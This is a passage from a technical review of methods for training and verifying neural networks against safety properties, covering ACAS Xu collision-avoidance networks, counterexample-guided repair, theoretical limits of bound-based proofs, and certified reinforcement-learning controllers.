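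| 9 reported safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 reported safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

The percentages without splitting correspond to 34 of 36 networks and 8 of 9, so on this benchmark training on DeepPoly bounds was enough for all but three networks, which succeeded only with splitting. Splitting also raised mean accuracy by almost two percentage points and lengthened the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. The experiment does not show whether splitting during training helps, because the runs with splitting also began with up to 5,000 boxes. Runs that kept those initial boxes without splitting them further would have separated the two effects.

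### Accuracy as agreement with the original networks

"Accuracy" in this table means agreement with the original network, and most of the original networks violated a property. If a trained network corrects a bad advisory at a test point, its accuracy falls. Lin and colleagues saw this problem, so they also trained the nine safe networks.

For most of the networks, however, such corrections explain almost none of the disagreement. Nearly all the violations are of property 2, which applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The networks cover distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, so this region makes up about one five-thousandth of the state space and contains, on average, one of the 5,000 test points.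 But a mean accuracy of 96.10 per cent implies that about 195 test points received a new advisory. Nearly all of these changes are side effects at points where property 2 does not apply.

The nine safe networks support this reading. They had no reported violation to correct, yet training changed 3.75 per cent of their advisories. One likely cause is that DeepPoly cannot prove every property that holds, so ART has to adjust the weights until the proof succeeds. Another is the small training set of 10,000 points, which comes to about six per dimension when spread over a five-dimensional grid. Each original network learned from about 2.7 million points of the lookup table.

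These figures make it hard to judge whether the side effects are dangerous. Uniform sampling gives close encounters little weight, since distances below 5,000 feet are only 8 per cent of the range. The accuracy figure also does not distinguish a changed advisory at 40,000 feet, which may mean a slightly early turn, from one at 3,000 feet, which may leave no time for a correction.

### The Collision Detection dataset

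Ehlers published the Collision Detection dataset in 2017, together with a method for verifying neural networks. The dataset's network predicts whether two vehicles will collide but does not steer them, so even a proof that its predictions are always correct could not show that the vehicles will avoid a collision.

The 500 properties are also narrower than those of ACAS Xu. Each one requires the network to keep the same answer within a safety margin around a particular data point. Inputs outside these margins have no guarantee.

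Lin and colleagues trained their own network, with hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 neurons, on the dataset's training and test sets.

| Network | Properties | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 328 of 500 satisfied | 99.87% | – |
| ART with splitting | 481 of 500 proved | 96.83% | 583 seconds |
| ART without splitting | 420 of 500 proved | 86.3% | 419 seconds |

Splitting helped much more here than on ACAS Xu, adding 61 proofs and about ten percentage points of accuracy. The comparison with the original network is harder to interpret because the two networks differ in architecture as well as training.

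Because ART stopped in a local minimum, it never met the condition for returning a finished network. The 481 proofs are still valid, since zero loss on a property proves it regardless of the other properties' losses. The remaining 19 properties are unproved. DeepPoly may have been too coarse to prove some of them, and the network may violate others. A complete verifier could settle each case. The network therefore satisfies at least 481 properties and possibly all 500.

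Accuracy on this benchmark means agreement with the dataset's own labels. It fell from 99.87 to 96.83 per cent, which Lin and colleagues call a small drop, but the error rate rose about 24-fold, from 0.13 to 3.17 per cent. Some of these errors may be missed collisions and others false alarms, and a user of the classifier would want to know the proportions.

### Retraining on counterexamples

A simpler approach is to find inputs that break a property, add them to the training data and train again. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of this on eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten properties. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the properties' regions, and the other used all the counterexamples that the verifier ReluVal had found. Both also used the ordinary training points and measured violations with the same distance as ART, applied to single outputs. They failed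 to enforce the properties in most cases and sometimes reduced accuracy considerably. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample runs after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement, and concluded that it is difficult to produce safe networks this way.

That conclusion was too broad, because *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) got good results from counterexamples by searching for them again after every round of training. The program uses a function that is negative exactly where an input violates the property, and a global optimiser looks for the function's lowest values, which are the worst violations. Retraining then adds a penalty for each counterexample to the ordinary loss. If a counterexample survives the retraining, its penalty weight doubles. When the optimiser finds no more violations, the verifier ERAN tries to prove the property, and any counterexample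 it finds sends the program back to retraining. SpecRepair is therefore also correct by construction, though its proof comes from a separate last step and it trains only on single points.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared it with three other tools on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, each limited to three hours. The tool nRepair, from Dong and colleagues' *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. DL2 builds logical rules into the training loss but doesn't prove that the trained network satisfies them, so ERAN checked its results afterwards. Minimal modification searches for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the property, but it timed out on every task.

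| Tool | Proved | Failed | Unknown or timed out | Median agreement with original | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 8 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 7 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 seconds |

SpecRepair also kept the scores themselves close to the original, with a median error of 0.1, against almost 2,000 for nRepair.

The comparison did not include ART, but the published results suggest a trade-off. ART proved that every network satisfied its properties and changed about 4 per cent of the advisories, while SpecRepair left eight tasks unsolved but usually changed only about 0.5 per cent. SpecRepair's successes were all on property 2. No tool in the comparison produced a proven repair for property 7, property 8, or a task that combined properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 on one network, whereas ART proved all of a network's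 properties together. Training on whole regions seems to have its clearest advantage when a network must satisfy several properties, since a repair made at one point can break another property somewhere the search has not yet covered.

The 36 tasks differ from the 36 unsafe networks in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues list violations of both property 2 and property 8 for the same network, so the 36 violations that the Reluplex study found in 2017 belong to only 35 networks. Dong and colleagues count 34 violations of property 2, one of property 8 and one of property 7, for which the 2017 check had timed out. Success rates from different papers therefore refer to slightly different sets of tasks, but this doesn't affect ART's proofs, which cover all 45 networks.

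A counterexample loop may also run forever, because each round of training can create new violations. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), Boetius, Leue and Sutter study when the loop is guaranteed to end. They also repaired violations of property 2 in 34 ACAS Xu networks and compared each repaired network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, a much finer check than 5,000 random points.

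*Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (Muraro, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, applied a similar loop to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS uses 40 networks, each with three inputs because both aircraft fly at constant speeds. When the verifier Marabou finds a counterexample, Muraro's program computes the smallest change to the five scores that would satisfy the property. It then adds ten slightly varied copies of the corrected point to the training data, trains for one epoch and verifies again.

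Muraro adapted eight properties from earlier work on ACAS Xu. Six apply to all 40 networks, and the program proved all six for every network after about 14 rounds on average. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 8.1 in the worst case. The labels come from the HorizontalCAS lookup table, so accuracy is a better test here than agreement with a flawed network.

But proving one of these properties may establish little. Property 1 requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away on the left, on a heading within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite. A near mid-air collision begins at 500 feet, so if vertical separation is already lost, the property applies only after the near collision it should help prevent has begun.

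Property 4 requires a strong left turn in a region where the lookup table mostly advises something else. Proving it took about 44 rounds and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and the thesis gives no evidence that the new advice is safer than the table's. Property 8's description requires a strong right turn, but its formal statement requires a strong left turn. A verifier checks whichever version its user enters, so a successful proof would not reveal the error.

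### Patches, stored table entries and probabilities

If the fault lies in a small known region of inputs, a repair can leave the network's outputs elsewhere unchanged. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this with a separately trained network called a patch. The patch's outputs are added to the original network's scores only when a simple test shows that the input lies in the property's region. The method, PatchPro, trains the patch much as ART trains a whole network, with a loss based on DeepPoly bounds and ART's rule for choosing which boxes to split and where.

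Chi and colleagues tested ART and PatchPro on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. Both tools corrected all 500 counterexamples used for the repair and a further 5,000. As a side effect, ART changed an average of 5.2 per cent of the advisories on 5,000 test inputs, with a range of 1.5 to 9.9 per cent for individual networks, while PatchPro changed none. The three other repair tools in the test changed between 13 and 89 per cent. ART and PatchPro took similar times, at 17 and 21 seconds.

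PatchPro's result is zero because its patch is designed to be off almost everywhere. It still shows that networks can satisfy property 2 without ART's side effects. But each patch is as large as the network it corrects, so the patches would roughly double the networks' total memory to 6 MB, which is far below the developers' limit of 120 MB.

A few lines of ordinary code would also enforce property 2. Whenever an input lies in the region and "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the code could lower that score to just below the next one. The same method works for any property with a simple region and a condition that is easy to restore. Like a patch, this code can make the scores jump at the edge of the region. Training the property into the weights avoids such jumps and needs no extra test during flight.

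Chi and colleagues also ran ART on networks that classify handwritten digits, where the input is 784 pixels instead of five numbers. ART corrected between 0 and 60 per cent of the faulty images, usually less than a quarter, and reduced the networks' accuracy by 86 to 89 percentage points, to close to random guessing. It ran out of time or memory on the largest tasks for one of the networks. PatchPro corrected all the faulty images without reducing accuracy. But for larger networks that classify colour photographs, PatchPro works on an internal layer and estimates the possible values there from samples. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not sound, so those repairs are not proven.

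All of these methods enforce a short list of rules. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a more demanding approach that compares the network with the lookup table throughout the state space. The table's grid divides the space into boxes, and a verifier checks for each box whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. Where the check fails, the system stores the table's entry and uses it in place of the network's output. The combined system is no safer than the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision in some encounter, the combined system's advice can too. The paper provides the first publicly reproducible version of this approach, for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, and measures how the network's size, activation function and output format affect the memory the whole system needs.

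*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network violates a safety property when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution. On ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, while a branch-and-bound method timed out every time. Such bounds can help an engineer decide which violations to repair first. However, the paper's version of property 2 forbids "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, whereas the original 2017 rule forbids it from being the worst, so its probabilities do not measure how often the networks break the original rule.

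### Limits in theory

Three kinds of theoretical results suggest that such training will stay difficult, though each applies less directly to ART than it may seem.

Searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) note in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard, the corresponding level of difficulty. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) cites a paper by Sälzer and Lange whose title describes the problem as NP-complete "even for the simplest neural networks".

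These results concern the hardest cases, which evidently don't include the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues recall that verifying the original properties took from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. Their competition now allows less than two minutes. Training also has an advantage over verification because it can change weights that make the proof hard.

The second kind of result is a limit on what interval analysis can prove about any network. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider points on a line with two possible labels. The network must give the right label at each point and throughout every interval around it, up to the boundary with the next point. For a certain set of three points, no ReLU network of any shape allows interval analysis to prove all of this.

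For networks with one hidden layer, interval analysis fails with fewer points. Suppose the points are two units apart, their labels alternate, and each needs a margin of α on both sides. Then interval analysis cannot prove the margins for any such network once the number of points reaches 2/α + 5, rounded up. With a margin of 0.5, that is nine points. Networks with one hidden layer can have the required margins, so the limit comes from the method of proof. For its output to rise and fall between alternating labels, a network needs neurons whose effects partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds up the widths of their intervals instead.

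Splitting avoids much of this problem, because the theorems concern intervals that the analysis processes in one piece. The problem returns near a boundary between labels, where the margin shrinks to zero and the number of pieces grows without limit. These theorems therefore limit ART less than they limit interval training without splitting, but ART may need many boxes to achieve this.

One might hope that tighter bounds would make splitting unnecessary. Mao and colleagues prove that they cannot do so in general. They study convex relaxations, a family that includes DeepPoly and encloses the possible values in sets without dents or holes. In their example the inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

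u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Since (1, 1) lies halfway between the other two, every convex set that contains them also contains it. At (1, 1) the output would be 0, while the true minimum is 1. So an analysis that encloses the outputs of one layer at a time in a convex set cannot prove, for example, that the network's output is always at least 0.5, however precisely it analyzes the neurons within each layer.

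Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and that a relaxation spanning any fixed number of layers has the same weakness. They also prove that dividing the input region into suitable pieces removes the error. In the example, a single cut at x2 = 0 is enough to prove the property just mentioned. For x2 ≥ 0, the first layer's outputs lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), where the final expression is never below 2/3. The other half is its mirror image. Even the best convex bounds therefore sometimes need refinement.

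The third obstacle is that training with loose interval bounds often works better than training with tighter ones. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this with two characteristics of a relaxation other than tightness. One is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. The other is sensitivity, which is how strongly the bound reacts to such changes. Gradient descent works poorly on a loss that jumps or reacts too strongly, even if the loss is accurate. The study also finds that it is hard to improve a relaxation's tightness, continuity or sensitivity without making one of the others worse.

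DeepPoly's rule for choosing a lower line has such a jump. Take a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to u. When u is at most 1, DeepPoly uses the line q ≥ 0, so the neuron's lower bound is 0. When u is above 1, it uses q ≥ p, and the lower bound becomes −1. A weight update that moves u from 0.99 to 1.01 can therefore change the correctness loss abruptly, although the network has hardly changed. Small boxes reduce the effect because fewer neurons then have input ranges that include zero, and those ranges are narrower, which makes each jump smaller, since it is half the width of the range.

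## Training controllers on a finite grid of states

ART proves rules about single decisions, but a collision usually results from many decisions in a row. To rule one out, an analysis has to follow the closed loop from a set of states to the network's possible actions, from there to the next set of states, and so on. The error in each step's bounds enlarges the next set, which makes the next bounds looser. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) analysed a controller for a system with two state variables using Polar, a program that replaces a trained network with a polynomial and an error interval. The error interval for the action grew from ±0.98 at the third decision to ±4.47 at the fourth.

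One solution is to train a controller that is easier to follow because it chooses a single action for all the states in a box. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with refinement. It trains controllers by reinforcement learning, which needs no labelled examples. The controller acts in a simulation and receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward.

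### One round with the mountain car

In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to reach the hilltop on its right. Its state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. The network chooses a force a, and one time step later the car has

new p = p + v,
new v = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The hilltop is at p = 0.45, and the car receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes to get there.

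Trainify divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. For a car with position p and velocity v, the network therefore has four inputs, the lower and upper bounds of p and v. Suppose the car is at p = 0.13 with v = 0.01, in the box where p runs from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02. The network receives 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02, and returns, say, a force of 0.001. It would return the same force for any other state in the box. The simulation applies the force to the exact state, which takes the car to p = 0.14 and v = 0.0087. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms need almost no changes to work this way.

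After training, the program builds a finite system by working out where each box can lead. From the example box, the new position lies between 0 and 0.22. The cosine falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.825 at p = 0.2, so the new velocity lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. If neighbouring boxes are the same size, these ranges overlap four boxes, including the original. The program records a transition to each of the four, then does the same for every box reachable from the start.

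These ranges must not be too narrow, or the finite system will lack transitions that the car can make. The velocity range printed in the paper, −0.0035 to 0.0165, is wrong for this example. It corresponds to a force of −0.001 with the cosine fixed at 1, and it excludes the velocity of 0.0189 that a car at p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 would reach. This may be only an error in the text, but the program could also produce ranges that are too narrow. It computes them with SciPy, a general-purpose numerical library whose optimisers can stop at a local extreme. The proof therefore depends on the optimisers finding the true extremes.

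A program called a model checker then examines every path through the finite system to test whether the required properties hold. Jin and colleagues write these properties in ACTL, a logic for statements about every path, such as "on every path, the car always stays within these bounds" or "on every path, the car eventually reaches the hilltop". If the ranges are correct, every trajectory of the car follows some path in the finite system, so a property that holds on all paths also holds for the car. A property can also hold for the car but fail in the finite system, because the finite system can contain paths that the car could not follow.

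The example box contains such a path. The box is one of its own successors, so the finite system has a path that stays there forever and never reaches the hilltop, which violates the second property. But with a force of 0.001, each step in this box lowers the car's velocity by at least 0.00106, so within 19 steps the velocity is negative and the car has left the box. The counterexample is therefore spurious. Trainify refines the box without checking whether the counterexample is real, because the check would require the exact starting state of the path, which the boxes do not record.

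**Refining.** The property involves only the position, so Trainify cuts the box only in that dimension, at p = 0.1, which keeps the number of boxes down. The network receives a different input for each half, so it can learn a different force for each. The round then starts again with training on the finer grid.

In this example, the cut does not remove the spurious path. Under the same force, each half is still one of its own successors, because a car that is almost standing still barely changes position. Boxes less than about 0.001 high in the velocity dimension would remove the path, but the rule for this property never cuts that dimension. Removing the path therefore depends on the initial grid as well as the refinement.

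Splitting a box in Trainify changes the network's input and therefore the controller, whereas splitting a region in ART only tightens the bounds.

### What one action per box gains and costs

With one action per box, a single evaluation of the network gives the exact action for the whole box. The analysis then only has to bound the effect of this known, constant action on the vehicle. Because it needs no bounds on the network, it works with any activation function, and the amount of computation hardly depends on the network's size.

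The drawback is coarser control, since the controller cannot respond to differences within a box and its action can jump at the edges. The method also requires known equations of motion and a network that always returns the same action for the same input. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Trainify eases this problem a little during the check by merging boxes that differ only in variables that do not appear in the property.

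Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks with at most four state variables. The tasks were the mountain car, swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, steering two small mathematical systems called B1 and B2 to a target, and steadying TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. For comparison, they trained networks in the ordinary way and analysed them with Verisig 2.0, a program that bounds the states a system can reach when a trained network controls it. Where the table gives two figures, they are for a smaller and a larger network. All times are in seconds, and those for Trainify are averages per round.

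| Task | Property | Training | Check | Ordinary network with Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Reaches the hilltop | 306 / 453 | 26.8 / 29.1 | Proved in 45.5 / 3,709 |
| Mountain car | Fast enough near p = 0.2 | 302 / 462 | 5.9 / 7.1 | Not supported |
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90° | 771 | 1.2 | Not supported |
| Cart-pole | Stays within bounds for n steps | 135 | 3,266 | Not supported |
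| B1 | Reaches the target | 52 / 32 | 89 / 66 | Proved in 4.6 / 28.2 |
| B1 | Stays within bounds | 43 / 25 | 5.3 / 3.8 | Proved in 4.6 / 28.2 |
| B2 | Reaches the target | 17 / 9 | 1.2 / 1.3 | Unproved |
| B2 | Stays within bounds up to the target | 9 / 6 | 1.3 / 1.7 | Not supported |
| TORA | Stays within bounds for n steps | 402 / 495 | 1,132 / 1,242 | Proved in 1,271 / 6,829 |

Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property, compared with 8 for the ordinary networks. These counts overstate the difference in safety, because in six of the eight unproved cases the verification program, Verisig 2.0, could not express the property. Simulations found violations in three of the eight, the cart-pole and both B2 networks that were supposed to reach the target. The remaining five are unproved but have no known violations.

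The times support the claim about network size. On the mountain car, the larger network raised Trainify's checking time from 27 to 29 seconds and Verisig 2.0's from 46 seconds to over an hour. For small networks, though, Trainify can be much slower, as on B1. Jin and colleagues do not report how many rounds each task took, so the total time is unknown.

Coarser control did little harm on these tasks. Of the ten Trainify networks, four earned a higher reward than their ordinary counterparts, four earned the same, and two (both on B2) earned about 12 per cent less. The Trainify networks also lost less reward when Jin and colleagues added moderate noise to the state, because a slightly wrong measurement often falls in the same box as the true state and leads to the same action.

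A controller with one action per box is in effect a lookup table, which a neural network can store compactly. Van der Velden (2020) started from that observation in *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*. Existing methods could already compute provably correct controllers, but the resulting tables were too large for small embedded computers, much like those of ACAS Xu. Van der Velden's program, COSYNNC, alternates between training a network and verifying it on an abstraction of the system. Two years later, Trainify added refinement driven by counterexamples.

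### Following the reachable set

Trainify rounds each set of successor states up to whole boxes, so it counts some unreachable states as reachable. BBReach, by Tian and colleagues, also uses a single action per box but tracks the reachable set more closely.

The boxes enter the network through an extra first layer whose weights stay fixed during training. For an input x whose range starts at L, with boxes of width d, this layer computes

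lower end = L + d × ⌊(x − L)/d⌋, upper end = lower end + d,

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. With boxes of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. After training, BBReach starts from a box of initial states and repeats four steps:

1. Cut the current set along the grid lines.
2. Evaluate the network once for each piece to get its action.
3. Enclose all the states that the piece can reach during the next time step under that action.
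4. Merge resulting boxes that overlap or nearly touch, and return to step 1.

In step 3, BBReach encloses the solution of the equations of motion in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. In one example the equations are x1′ = x2 − x1³ and x2′ = a, where a is the action and the prime marks a rate of change. If a piece has x1 between 0.15 and 0.2 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.3, and the action is 0.5, then after 0.1 time units x1 is between 0.172 and 0.232 and x2 is between 0.25 and 0.35. The Taylor model also covers every moment in between, so the check detects a vehicle that could cross an unsafe region between two decisions. Merging boxes in step 4 adds some unreachable states, but without it the number of boxes grows rapidly.

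Tian and colleagues prove that the computed sets contain every reachable state, and use these sets to prove reach-avoid properties, which require the system to reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. On seven tasks with two to six state variables and four networks each, BBReach proved all 28 cases. Polar proved 24, and Verisig 2.0, which does not support ReLU networks, proved 11 of the 14 it could handle. The other programs analysed ordinary networks while BBReach analysed networks trained for it, so the figures compare ways of obtaining a verified controller rather than the performance of verifiers on the same networks. The extra layer added at most 8 seconds to the training time, and the rewards were similar.

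The largest task is an adaptive cruise controller with six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of the car in front and of the controlled car. BBReach took 15 to 18 seconds on one processor core, regardless of the network. Polar took 11 minutes and Verisig 2.0 took 44 minutes on the larger of the two networks with smooth activation functions.

However, this does not prove that the cars will never collide, because the benchmark defines the unsafe region as a range of speeds for the two cars, with no condition on the distance between them. In the goal region, where the proof ends, the front car travels at about 22.8 metres per second and the controlled car at about 30, so the gap is still closing at about 7 metres per second. The proof also starts from a small set of states, in which each position varies by 1 metre and each speed by 0.05 metres per second. Proving that the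 cars avoid collisions in a realistic range of encounters would require many such proofs and a safety property that includes distance.

BBReach also leaves the choice of grid to the user. A fine grid can slow the analysis severely, which is why Polar was faster on some small networks. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. BBReach has no refinement step like Trainify's when a proof fails, though a later program, ReachECO, repairs controllers of this kind.

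### Finding the safe controllers before training

Trainify and BBReach train a controller and then check it. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) instead work out which controllers are safe first, then force the network to be one of them.

This is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On each piece, it outputs the action Kx + b, where x is the state and K and b are fixed. Sun and Shoukry divide the states into boxes and the possible values of K and b into cells. For each box and cell, they compute a set containing every state the system can reach in one step from that box under any controller in that cell.

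They then work backwards from the obstacles. A box counts as unsafe if every cell might lead from it to an obstacle or to another unsafe box, and they repeat this rule until they find no more unsafe boxes. From each remaining box, at least one cell is certain to lead only to remaining boxes, so a controller that always uses such a cell keeps the system away from the obstacles forever. Some of the discarded boxes may also be safe, because loose bounds on the next state can make a safe box appear unsafe.

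Each remaining box gets its own small network, which receives the exact state and can vary its action within the box. After training, a linear program changes the weights of the network's last layer so that K and b lie in the chosen cell, while limiting how far the actions change. Safety then holds however badly the training went, but reaching the goal depends on the quality of the training and needs a separate check.

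Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot whose three state variables give its position in the plane and its heading. They used 160 controller cells, with 552 boxes for one arrangement of obstacles and 904 for another. The whole process took about 16 minutes for the first arrangement and 26 for the second, and the robot avoided the obstacles in every run shown. They also trained ordinary networks of up to three layers of 128 neurons on the same data, and for each network they found starting points from which the robot hit an obstacle. The proof covers the robot's position at each time step but not between steps, while BBReach covers both.

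They also ran a controller on a small real car, which completed several laps of a track without leaving it. A motion-capture system measured the car's state, and the analysis allowed for a bounded error in the equations of motion.

To measure how the method scales, they used a simple linear system of adjustable size. Going from two to ten state variables increased the number of boxes from 69 to 17,664 and the time to record the transitions between them from under a second to 2.7 hours. This growth is still mild, because each added variable only doubled the number of boxes.

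### Training together with a certificate

Recent methods avoid the grid by training a certificate, a function that guarantees a property of the closed-loop system if it satisfies certain inequalities. The controller can then respond to the exact state. Kong and colleagues, for example, extend their certificate loss to train the certificate and a controller together, by differentiating through the equations of motion.

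Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, prove a property called contraction, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. One network is the controller, and a second defines how the distance between trajectories is measured. As in ART, the loss is computed from bounds over whole regions, so a loss of zero proves the property.

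The example is a quadrotor with ten state variables, and each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The proven region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds. It started with a region one hundredth of the final size in each dimension and enlarged the region whenever the loss reached zero.

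To keep the computation small, Harapanahalli and colleagues divided the region only by roll and pitch, into 100 pieces. For each piece, the bounds produce a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are intervals, and an inequality must hold for the worst case. Trying every combination of end points would take 2^100 checks, so they used an older theorem about interval matrices that reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024, which a graphics processor handles in parallel.

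Contraction helps avoid collisions only indirectly, by bringing the quadrotor towards a path that a planner supplies and that the quadrotor can fly. Its distance from the path, measured by the learned metric, halves about every seven seconds. The ordinary distance may first grow, by up to a factor of seven with the constants used here, so the path must leave a wide enough margin around obstacles. The guarantee also requires a tube around the path to lie inside the proven region. Some simulated flights left the region and returned, and the proof does not cover those flights. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the quadrotor stays inside the region and a way to respect limits on the control inputs.

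Other methods train on counterexamples, then use a verifier for the proof. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a certificate that bounds the effect of disturbances on the closed loop. Their certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on matrix inequalities.

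Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, prove a property closer to collision avoidance. They keep the controller fixed and train a certificate V, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. V has to satisfy two conditions for every state x:

if V(x) ≤ 0, then x violates no safety constraint;
if V(x) ≤ 0, then V ≤ 0 at the next state as well.

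A system that starts where V ≤ 0 therefore stays there and remains safe at every later step. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis is the classical way to compute such a function, but it normally requires a grid over the whole state space.

Earlier training of this kind searched for counterexamples by starting at single points and moving towards larger violations, which can miss violations elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead label random states as violating or not, then fit decision trees to find boxes of states where violations are common. They draw training points from these boxes and keep only the real violations. When they find no more, an exact verifier checks both conditions. This search can miss violations without making the final proof unsound.

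The table compares the two kinds of training. The certified share is the proportion of safe states that the certificate covers, where "safe" means that the fixed controller caused no violation in 100 simulated steps.

| System | State variables | Certified share, earlier | Certified share, enumeration | Time, earlier | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
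| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer model car | 4 | – | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every system, but it did not enlarge the certified region on the cart-pole, probably because boxes fit the curved edge of that system's unsafe region poorly. The cart-pole certificate still excludes more than half of the states from which the controller would have been safe.

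Clement and colleagues then used the certificate as a shield for the RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the main controller's action and, if V would become positive, applies the fixed controller's action instead. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car collided every time under the main controller alone and never collided with the shield. On a real track, the shielded car drove around six obstacles.

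The fixed controller, for which the verifier had proved both conditions, collided in four of the five simulated runs when it drove on its own. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only to a car that starts where V ≤ 0 and moves exactly as a learned model predicts. In that model, the free space on either side of the car stays constant, but in the simulation it changes as the car approaches an obstacle. The shield could also brake when the car left the certified region or its operating limits, and the proof does not cover this braking. The experiment does not show how many collisions were avoided because of the certificate and how many because of the brakes.

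## Collisions found by searching backwards from unsafe states

A controller that chooses one action for each box of states is easy to follow through a long series of decisions. The 45 ACAS Xu networks respond to the exact state, but in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) rounded the state before it reached the network, so that every state in a box led to the same action. They then searched backwards from states in which the two aircraft are already too close, to find an encounter that leads there. The search usually took less than a minute, and the collisions it found also happen without the rounding.

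### What the ten properties leave open

The ten ACAS Xu properties don't cover most of an encounter. Property 2 applies only to a distant, very slow intruder, and properties 3 and 4 only to one close ahead. All three also require a fast ownship. Property 7 covers every position and speed, but for only one of the 45 networks. If the ownship flies at 500 feet per second and the intruder is 20,000 feet away at the same height, there is still time for a turn to work, but no property applies unless the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the intruder's heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite.

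Wider regions would not be enough to rule out collisions, because each property concerns a single decision. For example, any turn satisfies property 3, so a network that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy it at every decision while the ownship flew almost straight at the intruder.

### Stepping back from a near collision

Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and at exactly the stated turn rate. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship flies straight too. Real conditions are much harder, so a collision found under these assumptions is a serious finding. A proof of safety under them would still have to be extended to more realistic conditions.

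The unsafe states are near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. In a valid starting state, they are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range the networks were designed for. The task is to check whether any path leads from a valid starting state to an unsafe one.

Searching backwards takes less computation because the unsafe states take up little space. With the intruder fixed at the centre and flying east, four 500-foot squares cover every unsafe position of the ownship. Two aircraft can close by up to 2,400 feet in a second, so a forward search would have to start from a ring 2,400 feet wide around the operating range. Covering that ring takes about 3,700 squares.

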